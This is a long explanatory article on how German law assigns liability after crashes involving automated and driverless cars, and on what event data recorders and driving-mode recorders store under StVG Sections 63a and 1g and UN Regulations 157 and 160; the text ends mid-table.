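# Crash recorders in self-driving cars: using recorded data to decide liability when German law leaves its ownership and sharing open

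## What a crash recorder in a self-driving car is, and what German law leaves open

A crash recorder in a self-driving car is a device that stores data about a journey, so that after a collision people can establish how the car moved and whether a person or the computer was controlling it. In a car that drives itself for part of a journey, control passes back and forth between the two. Since 2017 the German Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) has required a record of these changeovers, but it only partly regulates what happens to that record afterwards.

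Suppose a saloon runs into the back of a van in slow autobahn traffic and injures the van's driver. The woman at the wheel of the saloon says that the system was driving and that she had turned her attention away from the road, as the law allowed. The manufacturer says that the system had asked her to take over and that she had done so before the impact. Nobody outside the car could have seen whether she or the system was driving, and the damage would look the same either way.

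### The people involved

The saloon's keeper (Halter) is the person or company that runs the car on their own account, often but not always the legal owner. The keeper is strictly liable for damage that the car's operation causes, meaning liable even if no one was at fault. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she took proper care. A motor insurer covers them both, and the injured party, here the van's driver, can claim from that insurer directly. The manufacturer can also be liable if the car or its software was defective.

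The van's driver will therefore get compensation in almost every case, whichever account is true. The record matters most after the insurer has paid, when it may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), such attempts often fail because the insurer cannot prove a specific breach of duty. The systems are complex, and claimants have limited access to their data.

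A vehicle that needs no driver at all also involves a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and approve its manoeuvres.

### Two kinds of driving function

Engineers usually classify driving systems using the levels defined by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the system can drive wherever a competent human could. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. German law has special rules for Levels 3 and 4.

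Under the Road Traffic Act, an **automated driving function** is a system that drives while a driver stays ready to take over. It corresponds roughly to Level 3. The driver may look away, but must resume control without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when she notices, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Under Section 1a(4), which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in its pre-2026 wording, anyone who activates the function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even while not steering by hand. The legal driver may therefore not be the one actually driving the car. In the example, the woman was the legal driver throughout, and the dispute is about whether she or the system had control at the relevant moment.

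An **autonomous driving function** is a system that drives without a driver, only in an approved operating area, which is roughly Level 4. Under the statutory definition, published on the official portal Gesetze im Internet, the vehicle must be able to perform the driving task by itself within a defined operating area and must carry the technical equipment listed in Section 1e(2). The operating area is a specified stretch of public road space that an authority of the federal state concerned must approve.

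The technical supervisor does not watch the journey continuously. If a delivery van has broken down in the lane ahead and a driverless shuttle could pass it only by breaking a traffic rule, the shuttle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. After a crash, the argument is likely to be about that decision, the software or the keeper's maintenance, since there is no driver to blame. The keeper will usually be a company. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), the government's bill on these vehicles, assumes that private citizens will not be keepers of them in the foreseeable future.

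### Three sources of evidence

People often call any recorder in a car a "black box", but the differences between recorders matter in a claim. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, such as speed, braking and airbag deployment. A driving mode recorder logs changes of control, takeover requests and faults. UN rules call it a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and its German name is Fahrmodusspeicher. *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2023) lists it separately from the EDR, which is called Unfalldatenspeicher in German. Manufacturer's server data are vehicle data that the car sends to the manufacturer, which holds them. They sometimes include camera and sensor recordings.

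In the autobahn example, an EDR would help to show how fast the saloon was going and whether it braked. The driving mode recorder logs whether the system had handed over control, which is the point in dispute. The manufacturer's servers may hold much more detailed data, such as pictures of the van, but the manufacturer is a party to the dispute and controls that evidence.

Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires a driving-mode record for cars with an automated driving function. In 2017 the government told the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, that it did not want a general recording of data for investigating accidents, and that the provision would not capture driving style or the speed in a given situation. The drafters therefore did not intend Section 63a to give claimants a full reconstruction of a crash.

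### The legislation from 2017 to 2026

The 2017 amendment legalized the use of what the Act now calls automated driving functions, set out the driver's duties and added Section 63a. The government's draft of that section required only three facts to be recorded: whether the driver or the system was in control, whether the system had issued a takeover request, and whether a technical fault had occurred. This was meant to stop drivers from escaping responsibility with a blanket claim that the system had failed.

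The Bundesrat considered the draft on 10 March 2017 and found the data rules inadequate. Its objections, printed with the government's reply in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), cover most of the difficulties a claimant faces today. The Bundesrat asked whether the driver, the keeper, the manufacturer or the dealer responsible for sales in Germany had to store the data, and whether the data would be in a black box in the car or on a server belonging to the manufacturer or dealer. It also asked who had to hand the data over to a third party, how this would work technically and who would pay for it. It wanted the record to include the exact time, the car's position and the reason for each takeover request. It pointed out that a request because of a dirty speed-limit sign calls for a less urgent response than one because of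 an imminent collision.

The government agreed to name the keeper as the person who must arrange the transfer of data to third parties, and that rule is now in Section 63a(3). It refused to say who must store the data, arguing that this could not yet be determined conclusively because international requirements for the recorder were still being negotiated. An ordinance would settle the details, it said, once those requirements existed. The government also refused to lengthen the list of data to be stored, citing data minimisation, although the section as enacted does require position and time from satellite navigation. When the states asked whether the driver and keeper should have to consent before anyone passed on their data, the government replied that consent is irrelevant where the third party has an enforceable right.

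Waiting for international rules was reasonable in 2017 but is harder to defend now. Both Level 3 systems with German approval comply with UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems of this kind, so the government now has international rules to build on.

The 2021 act on autonomous driving (Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren) added Sections 1d to 1l, which allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Section 1g requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store its data, whereas the legislature had left open who must store the data from cars with drivers. The list of required data is much longer than the one in Section 63a, and the keeper must give the data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) on request if the authority needs them for its tasks. An ordinance of 2022 added detailed approval and operating rules for driverless vehicles, and another of 2025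 permitted remote driving.

The amendment of 12 May 2026 replaced the Act's phrase "hoch- oder vollautomatisiert" (highly or fully automated) with the single term "automatisiert" (automated). Both of the old adjectives referred to Level 3, which could confuse readers because EU law uses "fully automated" for Level 4 vehicles, as does one chapter heading in the research service's own paper. The transport committee's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), gives the reasons for the change as consistency with international standards and a clearer distinction from autonomous driving. Gesetze im Internet already prints Section 1a under its new heading. In older commentary on Section 63a, "vollautomatisiert" refers to a car with a driver in it.

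The amendment did not change the substance of the rules on recorded data. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), replaced the old phrase in the heading and first sentence of Section 63a. In Section 63b, which contains the power to make an ordinance, it only updated the name of the transport ministry. It did not change Section 1g. The Bundestag adopted the bill on 26 March 2026 with alterations, all of which appear in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). They cover matters such as residents' parking, the trade in penalty points, the digital driving licence and test permits, and none changes the three data provisions.

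Nine years after the Bundesrat's objections, the bill's only change to Section 63b was to correct the name of a ministry. It did make a practical difference to driverless vehicles elsewhere, as an EU type-approval can now replace the German operating permit. Data does not appear to have come up when the committee heard from experts, who talked mostly about parking and licences. The president of the KBA did raise autonomous driving, but to ask for uniform national rules on approving operating areas.

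### How many vehicles this concerns

There is no public count of Level 3 cars on German roads. The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages in April 2026 that it had approved two Level 3 systems. These are Drive Pilot from Mercedes-Benz, for the S-Class and the EQS at up to 95 km/h, and Personal Pilot L3 from BMW, for the 7 Series and i7 at up to 60 km/h. The approvals do not show how many cars have these systems. Both firms sold the function as an extra for about 6,000 euros and have not published how many customers bought it. The Federal Statistical Office has no figures, and registration statistics do not show which cars have the option.

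No vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026. About 250 vehicles had permits for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and around 15 projects were testing driverless buses and shuttles in public transport. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen both aimed to put robotaxis into service for business customers in Germany during 2026.

Carmakers have meanwhile pulled back from Level 3 in private cars. Early in 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced that the new S-Class would not have Level 3 for the time being, and BMW dropped it from the 7 Series. The reasons were high costs and weak demand. Both companies turned to Level 2 systems, which Section 63a does not cover. A driver must supervise a Level 2 system constantly, so the legal reason for logging each handover no longer applies, although after a crash people will still argue about what the system did. Cars that already have Level 3 stay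 on the road, and their keepers remain subject to the Act. Section 63a therefore governs a small fleet, of unknown exact size, that may not grow much soon, while driverless fleets under Section 1g could become more common.

### The gap

Section 63a specifies what a car with an automated driving function must store when control passes between driver and system, when the system requests a takeover and when a fault occurs. It also requires the keeper to arrange the transfer of those data to a third party who needs them to bring, settle or resist a claim arising from a crash. Section 63b leaves it to a transport ministry ordinance to determine where the data are stored and who must store them. This is awkward because the keeper must arrange the release of data that may be on a manufacturer's server. The gap is narrower for driverless vehicles, because Section 1g names the keeper as the party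 who must store the data. Neither Section 63a nor Section 1g assigns ownership of the data.

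## Who pays after a crash in Germany, and which facts decide it

The saloon's keeper is strictly liable, so the insurer can often settle the van driver's claim before anyone has read any recorder data. Whether the saloon's driver or its automated system was in control matters if the loss is very large, if the driver has to defend her own conduct, or if the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer.

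### The keeper

Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires the keeper to pay for any death, injury or property damage that the car's operation causes. The keeper can plead force majeure, but German courts reserve that defence for extraordinary events from outside road traffic, so an error in the car's own software does not qualify. If somebody uses the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, although the keeper remains liable too if the keeper's own fault made the use possible. The handler therefore has to establish little more than that the saloon hit the van and injured its driver.

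Section 8 withholds this protection from anyone who was helping to operate the vehicle, which normally means its driver. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the exclusion probably still applies to someone who has let the system drive, because the Act treats her as the driver and expects her to stay ready to take over. So if the woman in the saloon is also hurt, she cannot rely on the rule that protects the van driver. A passenger in a driverless shuttle can rely on it, since he has no part in operating the vehicle. Section 8 also exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but that exemption does not cover a driverless shuttle in autonomous operation.

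### The driver

Section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault unless she proves otherwise. If the system was driving, a court considers whether she met her duty under Section 1b to take over when the system asked her to, or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer held.

If the system was in control and made no takeover request, the driver has a good but incomplete defence. The insurer's opponent may argue that thick fog or a police officer waving at the traffic should have alerted her, and a log of takeover requests cannot show what she could see. Her defence is also weaker if she used the function in a way the manufacturer's system description did not allow. If she ignored a takeover request, the presumption of fault will be very hard to rebut.

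The dispute in the example falls between these cases because the manufacturer says the woman had taken over before the impact. If she had, a court would have to judge her driving in the seconds she had left. Section 1a requires the system to ask the driver to take over with enough time to spare, and the manufacturer must give a binding declaration that the car meets this requirement. A very late request would so help the woman and count against the manufacturer.

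If she is also the keeper, clearing herself as the driver does not end her liability, because she remains liable as keeper.

### The other vehicle and the injured party's own fault

The saloon's insurer may say that the van contributed to the crash, for example by swerving into the saloon's lane. Section 17 divides the loss between the keepers according to the circumstances, especially the extent to which one side or the other mainly caused the damage. If repairs to the van cost 20,000 euros and a court attributes 30 per cent of the responsibility to the van, its keeper recovers 14,000 euros. Section 18 applies the same method to the drivers.

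A keeper can escape this sharing by showing that the accident was unavoidable, which requires both the keeper and the driver to have taken every care the situation demanded. The defence fails if the accident resulted from a defect in the vehicle's condition or a failure of its equipment, which on a natural reading includes a failed driving system. The saloon's keeper could therefore lose the defence because of a system failure even if the woman did everything right. The keeper can plead only force majeure against a pedestrian or cyclist.

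Section 9 reduces the claim if the injured party was also at fault, for instance if the van driver was not wearing a seat belt. For property damage, the fault of whoever had control of the property counts against its owner, so the van driver's mistakes reduce the van owner's claim. The saloon's driving mode recorder is little help here, because the handler needs evidence of how the van moved and what its driver did. That evidence may come from event data recorders, cameras or witnesses.

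### The claim against the insurer

Section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act (Versicherungsvertragsgesetz, VVG) lets the van driver claim directly against the saloon's insurer. The compulsory policy covers the saloon's legal owner, keeper and driver. According to Pütz and colleagues, the law generally gives the insurer three months to process the claim. They consider this a strong system for victims, who know whom to contact and do not have to work out which of the insured people was responsible.

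Under Section 15 of the Road Traffic Act, the van driver loses his rights under the Act if he does not report the accident to the liable party within two months of learning of the damage and of that party's identity. He keeps them if the delay was not his fault or if the liable party heard about the accident in some other way within that time.

### What the caps mean for a serious injury

Section 12 limits what a victim can recover under these rules. For death and personal injury, the cap is normally 5 million euros per event. It rises to 10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the damage, or if the damage occurred in the operation of an autonomous driving function. The corresponding caps for property damage are 1 million and 2 million euros. Higher limits apply to commercial passenger transport when more than eight passengers are killed or injured.

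Suppose the van driver needs lifelong care, his damages come to 7 million euros, and he can rely only on strict liability. If the woman was driving by hand, the keeper's strict liability is capped at 5 million euros, which leaves him 2 million short. If the use of the system caused the crash, the cap is 10 million and he can recover the full amount.

The victim may well have another claim. Under Section 823(1) of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), a driver who negligently injures someone is liable without a cap, but Pütz and colleagues point out that the victim has to prove the negligence. The presumption in Section 18 does not help him recover more than the cap, because liability under that section has the same limits as the keeper's.

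In a rear-end collision, however, German courts normally infer that the driver behind was inattentive, driving too fast or following too closely. If the woman was driving by hand, the van driver would therefore probably recover the full 7 million from her insurer despite the lower cap. He would lose the 2 million above that cap if she was driving and nobody could establish fault, for instance because she had suddenly lost consciousness.

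The legislature doubled the Act's caps on strict liability for crashes that happen while a computer is driving, partly because a technical failure may leave victims with no negligent driver to sue.

The caps apply to each event, so more money depends on which cap applies if more people are hurt. If a passenger in the van has a claim worth 3 million euros, the total rises to 10 million. At the lower cap, Section 12(2) cuts each claim in half, to 3.5 million for the driver and 1.5 million for the passenger. At the higher cap, both receive the full amount.

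For automated functions, the higher liability cap applies only if the damage occurred because of the function's use, so a log showing that the function was on does not quite settle which cap applies. If the driver took over one second before the impact, a court might still find that the system caused the crash by putting her in a situation she could not escape. The wording for autonomous functions is broader, since it covers damage that occurs during their operation. Level 2 systems do not qualify for the higher cap.

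Losses from very large accidents can exceed even the higher cap. Pütz and colleagues cite a crash in which a driver's error led to a collision between a car and a train. The train derailed and hit another train, killing ten people and injuring about 80, and the insured loss came to about 30 million euros. If an automated system had caused the same accident without any fault by the driver, strict liability would have covered at most 12 million euros, 10 million for the injuries and 2 million for the property. The victims would have had to seek the remaining 18 million from the manufacturer, even though German insurance policies commonly cover up to 100 million euros. Pütz and colleagues therefore recommended raising the caps further.

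### Driverless vehicles and the technical supervisor

The keeper of a driverless vehicle has the same strict liability as any other keeper, with the higher caps. Section 18's presumption of fault does not apply because there is no driver, and the Act does not create a similar presumption for the technical supervisor. To hold the supervisor personally liable, a victim must prove negligence under the Civil Code.

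Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act lists the duties by which a court would judge the supervisor. She must approve a proposed manoeuvre if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. She must deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. She must also respond to signals about the state of the equipment, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop.

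If the supervisor let the shuttle pass a broken-down delivery van although the pictures showed an oncoming cyclist, she was probably negligent. If the pictures arrived late or did not show the cyclist, the equipment or the radio connection may be at fault. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre she specifies and must not carry it out if it would endanger people, so her mistake does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. The important facts are what the vehicle sent her, when she received it and what she did next.

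The keeper also has duties, including maintaining the driving system regularly and making sure that somebody performs the technical supervisor's tasks. A company that understaffs its control room may face an uncapped claim for its own negligence. The 2021 act on autonomous driving also requires the keeper's insurance to cover the technical supervisor, so a victim who proves the supervisor's fault can still claim from the insurer.

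### The manufacturer under the old rules

The Product Liability Act of 1989 (Produkthaftungsgesetz) applies to cars placed on the market before 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defective product injures someone or damages certain kinds of property. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented it, how people could be expected to use it and when it came onto the market. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

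A fault recorded in the log is different from a defect in this sense. If the software ran as its developers intended but still did not recognise the van, the log may show no fault. A logged fault may also have a cause other than a defect, such as a stone that cracked a sensor during the drive.

Pütz and colleagues examined several limits of the old Act. It does not cover damage to the defective car itself. It covers other property only if it is of a kind normally meant for private use and the injured party mainly used it privately, which rules out most delivery vans. It excludes property damage up to 500 euros and caps personal injury claims at 85 million euros for all products with the same defect. The manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the car came onto the market, or if nobody could have detected it with the scientific and technical knowledge of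 the time. Claims expire ten years after the manufacturer put the car into circulation.

General tort law fills some of these gaps. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code also applies to manufacturers, without a cap or an exclusion for commercial property. It requires fault, but since a 1968 judgment on a contaminated poultry vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice has required the manufacturer to disprove fault once the claimant has shown that a defect arising in the manufacturer's area of responsibility caused the damage. The courts also expect manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and respond to dangers that emerge. An insurer that has paid for repairs to a delivery van would probably have to claim under Section 823(1), and it would still need to prove the defect.

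### What changes on 9 December 2026

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 European rules, and Germany is implementing it through a new Product Liability Act. The government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), to the Bundesrat in December 2025. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed it in the second week of October 2026. The new rules are meant for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), written while the bill was in committee.

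Software now counts as a product however the supplier delivers it (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). For cars, the rules on updates probably matter more. Under the old Act, the manufacturer could rely on the car's condition on the day it came onto the market. Under the new rules, a faulty update or a missing security update can make the manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If an update in 2028 makes a car worse at recognising stationary vans, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the software was sound in 2027.

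The reform removes the 500-euro threshold for property damage and the 85-million-euro cap. The German industry federation BDI objected to the removal of liability limits in an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), warning that the reform would shift the balance against industry and invite abusive lawsuits. The Directive now excludes commercial property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, so a plumber who also takes his van on holiday can claim for damage to it. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some situations.

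Under the Directive, the manufacturer still does not have to pay for damage to the defective car itself. The Directive keeps the ten-year limit on claims but extends it to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. It also keeps the defence that nobody could have detected the defect, although member states may depart from this.

Every Level 3 car on German roads before the cut-off date of 9 December 2026 came onto the market under the old rules, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW have since pulled back from the technology. The old Act will therefore govern most crashes involving Level 3 cars for years. Driverless vehicles that enter service later will fall under the new Act. The Directive's recitals treat a product as new when a software update substantially modifies it, which might bring some older cars under the new rules. The courts will have to decide how large an update must be to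 count as a substantial modification.

### The insurer's recourse against the manufacturer

Once the insurer has paid the van driver, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. In that case the keeper has a claim against the manufacturer, and Section 86 of the Insurance Contract Act transfers that claim to the insurer, up to the amount it has paid. The government relied on this mechanism in 2017, when it left manufacturers out of the liability rules in the Road Traffic Act.

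Pütz and colleagues argued in 2018 that the mechanism would often fail and leave the cost with the keeper's insurer, partly because of the limits of the Product Liability Act. They also doubted that motor insurers could prove a software defect, which takes engineering knowledge and vehicle data that insurers had not previously needed. Insurers had little experience of suing carmakers because more than 90 per cent of accidents were due to human error. An insurer that could not estimate its chances of winning might not sue.

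They also questioned whether motor insurers would want to succeed in recovering their losses from manufacturers. If the whole industry regularly did so, the risk would move from motor insurance to product liability insurance, and motor insurers would lose premium income. The keeper cannot force his insurer to pursue the manufacturer, even though he may lose his no-claims discount if the loss is not recovered.

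The argument about money is less convincing than the argument about proof. An insurer that drops a good claim bears the whole loss itself, while the premium income it would be protecting depends on what all its competitors do. There are also too few Level 3 cars for recourse to affect the motor insurance market much. The paper gives no figures on how often insurers had dropped promising claims. In 2026, the Bundestag's research service still described the difficulty of proof as a common reason why recourse fails.

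The paper also argues that it matters who pays after a crash, even if car owners pay in the end through their insurance premium or the price of the car. It matters to the individual keeper who loses a discount, and it affects safety, because a manufacturer that has to pay for its crashes must charge more for an unreliable car and will find that car harder to sell.

Their most far-reaching proposal was a rebuttable presumption that the product was defective whenever a car crashed in automated mode. This would have made data from the driving mode recorder much more powerful evidence. Once an insurer had used it to show that the system was driving, the manufacturer would have had to prove that the driver or keeper was to blame. The new Directive does not go that far, but it adopts much of what they wanted on thresholds, caps, updates and proof, though only for newer products.

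### The deciding facts

The table lists the rules in roughly the order a claims handler encounters them. The last column shows whether each rule depends on who was in control at the relevant moment.

| Rule | Who pays | Fact that decides it | Does control matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (StVG Section 7) | Keeper | Whether the vehicle's operation caused the harm | No |
| Presumed fault (StVG Sections 18 and 1b) | Driver | Who was in control, whether the system gave a takeover request, and how the driver responded | Yes |
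| Apportionment (StVG Section 17) | Keepers and drivers, in shares | How far each side caused the crash, and whether a vehicle or its system failed | Sometimes |
| Injured party's own fault (StVG Section 9) | Injured party bears a share | What the injured party did | No |
| Direct claim (VVG Section 115) | Motor insurer | Whether an insured person is liable | Rarely |
| Caps (StVG Section 12) | Sets the limit for keeper and driver | Whether an automated or autonomous function caused the damage | Yes |
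| Negligence (BGB Section 823) | Driver, without a cap | Whether the driver was careless, for example by ignoring a takeover request | Yes |
| Supervisor's negligence (BGB Section 823, StVG Section 1f) | Technical supervisor, without a cap | What the vehicle signalled and how the supervisor responded | No, the system was driving |
| Product liability (old or new Act, BGB Section 823) | Manufacturer | Whether a defect in the system caused the harm | Yes, as a first step |
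| Recourse (VVG Section 86) | Manufacturer reimburses the insurer | Whether the insurer can prove that defect | Yes, as a first step |

### Who needs the record most

Strict liability makes the record less important to most victims than to insurers, who can hardly begin a recourse claim without evidence that the system was in control. The keeper shares the insurer's interest if a no-claims discount is at stake.

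To recover losses above the cap, someone with very serious injuries has to prove either that the driver was negligent or that the car was defective. He needs much the same evidence for this as the insurer does.

The woman in the saloon may need the record more than anyone. If she is injured, she cannot claim under the keeper's strict liability, and her claim for compensation is likely to be against the manufacturer. She must then prove a defect in a car that probably falls under the old Act, while the manufacturer argues that she was driving. Unlike the van driver, she cannot leave that argument to the insurers.

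## What the recorders store and what they miss

The law required the woman's saloon to create two files, and neither would give her a picture of the van. The event data recorder's file covers the last five seconds before the impact in some detail, but it doesn't include a date, place or name. The driving mode recorder's file may go back months, but it contains only single time-stamped entries and no information about speed.

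### The event data recorder

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the technical rules for event data recorders in cars and vans. It comes from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) applies the version known as the 01 series of amendments and adds requirements on tampering and anonymity.

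The European Union's General Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires new vehicles to have a recorder. The rule has applied to new types of car and van since 6 July 2022 and to every new car and van since 7 July 2024. For buses and lorries, it applies to new types from 7 January 2026 and to every new vehicle from 7 January 2029. The van in the example may be too old to have a recorder.

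The recorder continuously overwrites a short buffer in temporary memory. When a trigger occurs, it saves the buffer permanently and adds data from the crash itself. There are four triggers:

- the car's forward speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds
- its sideways speed changes by the same amount in the same time
- a restraint that works only once, such as an airbag, fires
- a device that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates

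The recorder saves two readings a second for the five seconds before the crash. Each reading includes speed, accelerator position, whether the driver was pressing the brake pedal, steering angle, acceleration, rate of turn, and the status of the anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking. At 95 km/h, the top speed of the Mercedes system, a car travels about 13 metres between two readings.

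After the impact, the recorder saves the car's change in speed 100 times a second for at most a quarter of a second. For a rollover, the regulation's suggested recording time is five seconds. The file also contains a snapshot from about one second before the crash, which shows whether the occupants were wearing seat belts and whether certain warning lamps were on.

The 01 series also requires the status of cruise control and of several kinds of automatic steering, with "actively controlling" as one possible value. An event data recorder may therefore indicate that a system was steering in the last five seconds. This is particularly useful for Level 2 cars, which Section 63a does not cover. But manufacturers do not have to fit a sensor just to fill a field in the table, so the recorded data vary between models.

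The memory must hold at least three events. A new event normally overwrites the oldest one, but the recorder locks an event in which an airbag or a pedestrian protection device fired. The driver cannot switch the recorder off.

UNECE excludes the vehicle identification number, the car's position, information about the driver, and the date and time from the required data. Event data also excludes audio and video. These exclusions protect privacy, but they mean the file alone does not prove which crash it belongs to. The recorder counts how many times someone has switched the car on, and the file includes the count at the crash and at the download. If the two numbers are close, the event is probably recent.

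### The driving mode recorder under UN rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the rules for driving mode recorders in the Level 3 cars now on German roads. It covers what the UN calls automated lane keeping systems and has been in force since 22 January 2021.

The recorder must make an entry whenever the driver activates or deactivates the system. A deactivation entry must show whether she used the off switch, steered, or used the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel. The recorder must also log each takeover request with its cause. The cause may be a planned event such as the end of the motorway, an unplanned event, a system failure, or a driver who is unresponsive, out of her seat or not wearing her belt.

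The recorder also logs:

- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input by the system
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a trigger signal for the event data recorder
- a detected collision
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a stop because the driver has not taken over
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Amendments that raised the permitted top speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes also added entries for lane changes, including those the system aborts.

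Each entry has a date and a time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second. If several entries fall within the same second, the record must preserve their order. The software version installed at the time must also be identifiable, which matters if the claimant blames an update.

The log records only whole seconds, which is precise enough for some disputes but not for others. Suppose it shows a takeover request at 14:03:07, a steering override at 14:03:16 and a collision at 14:03:17. The driver did take over, as the manufacturer says, but she may have had almost two seconds before the impact or almost no time at all. The event data recorder's steering and brake readings, taken every half second, can help narrow this down.

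The regulation does not set a memory size, but the manufacturer must document the capacity. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote in the original text, one state planned to require room for 2,500 entries, which it equated with about six months of use.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulation documents, the UN working party responsible for these requirements agreed that the recorder's primary purpose was to monitor safety performance and identify when the system was in control. Settling liability was a secondary use of the data. This helps to explain why the recorder logs the cause of a takeover request but not the car's speed.

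### What Section 63a requires in addition

Read literally, section 63a(1) of the Road Traffic Act requires only coordinates and a time from satellite navigation at each change of control, takeover request or technical fault. It does not expressly require the entry to show which of these events occurred, or whether control passed to the driver or to the car. A log without that information could not show who was driving, so the section only makes sense if the car stores it too. The UN regulation clearly requires each entry to identify the type of event.

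The UN regulation is also more useful for determining causes. Cars with UN approval must record the reason for each takeover request, which the Bundesrat had wanted in the German list. They must also log a detected collision, whereas Section 63a requires no entry for the crash itself. An expert with only the German minimum data would need another source for the time of the impact to work out which entry was the last one before it.

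Under Section 63a, German law requires the recorder to store the car's position. *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2019 paper by Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger for the ESV vehicle safety conference, described a draft UN list that included GPS location, but the regulation that followed requires the date and time but not the position. A recorder that met only the UN minimum would therefore not comply with Section 63a. The position helps to tie the log to a particular crash, and it can show whether the car was on a road where the driver was allowed to use the system.

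### Driverless vehicles

For driverless vehicles, Section 1g(1) of the current Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, lists thirteen categories of data that the keeper must store:

1. the vehicle identification number
2. position
3. how often and when the autonomous function was in use, and when it was switched on and off
4. how often and when the technical supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres
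5. system monitoring data, including the software version
6. environmental and weather conditions
7. network parameters, such as transmission delay and available bandwidth
8. which safety systems were on or off, their condition, and what triggered them
9. acceleration, forwards and sideways
10. speed
11. the status of the lights
12. the power supply
13. commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside

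Under Section 1g(2), the keeper must save these data when the technical supervisor intervenes, when there is a conflict such as an accident or near-accident, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. Unlike the UN rule for event data recorders, this provision sets no minimum impact, so the keeper must save the data even if a shuttle only brushes against a cyclist. However, this depends on the shuttle detecting the event, and the Act does not define a near-accident. A shuttle that never detected the cyclist would have no basis for registering that it had nearly hit him.

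The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, the ordinance on approving and operating self-driving vehicles, sets out the technical details. The data store must be part of the vehicle and keep its contents without power. The AFGBV distinguishes between an uneventful journey, a journey with an event such as an accident, and an event after which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop.

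Annex 2 of the ordinance sets a format for each category. Coordinates have five decimal places, or roughly a metre, but the output lists points where the vehicle changed direction, so a straight stretch of road may produce very few. The times when the function was switched on and off are exact to the second. The weather data are temperature, brightness and whether the wipers were on, which would not reveal fog. Section 15 refers to Annex 2 for the exact times of storage, but the annex only refers back to the four occasions in the Act. The annex sets no sampling rate for speed or acceleration, so two compliant vehicles could produce very different records of the same braking manoeuvre.

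In the case of the shuttle whose supervisor approved a manoeuvre into the path of a cyclist, the record would show when she gave her approval, how slow the connection was and what command the vehicle received. It might not contain the pictures on which she based her decision, because the vehicle sent those to her and category 13 covers only what others send to the vehicle. Evidence of whether the cyclist was visible on her screen would have to come from control-room records, which Section 1g does not mention.

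### Which liability questions the records answer

The table compares the minimum contents under each set of rules. Individual manufacturers may store more.

| Liability question | Event data recorder (UN rules) | Driving mode recorder (UN rules) | StVG Section 63a | StVG Section 1g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system in control? | Partly, from the status of certain functions in the last 5 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
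| Did it request a takeover, and why? | No | Yes, with the cause | The request, but not the cause | No driver to ask |
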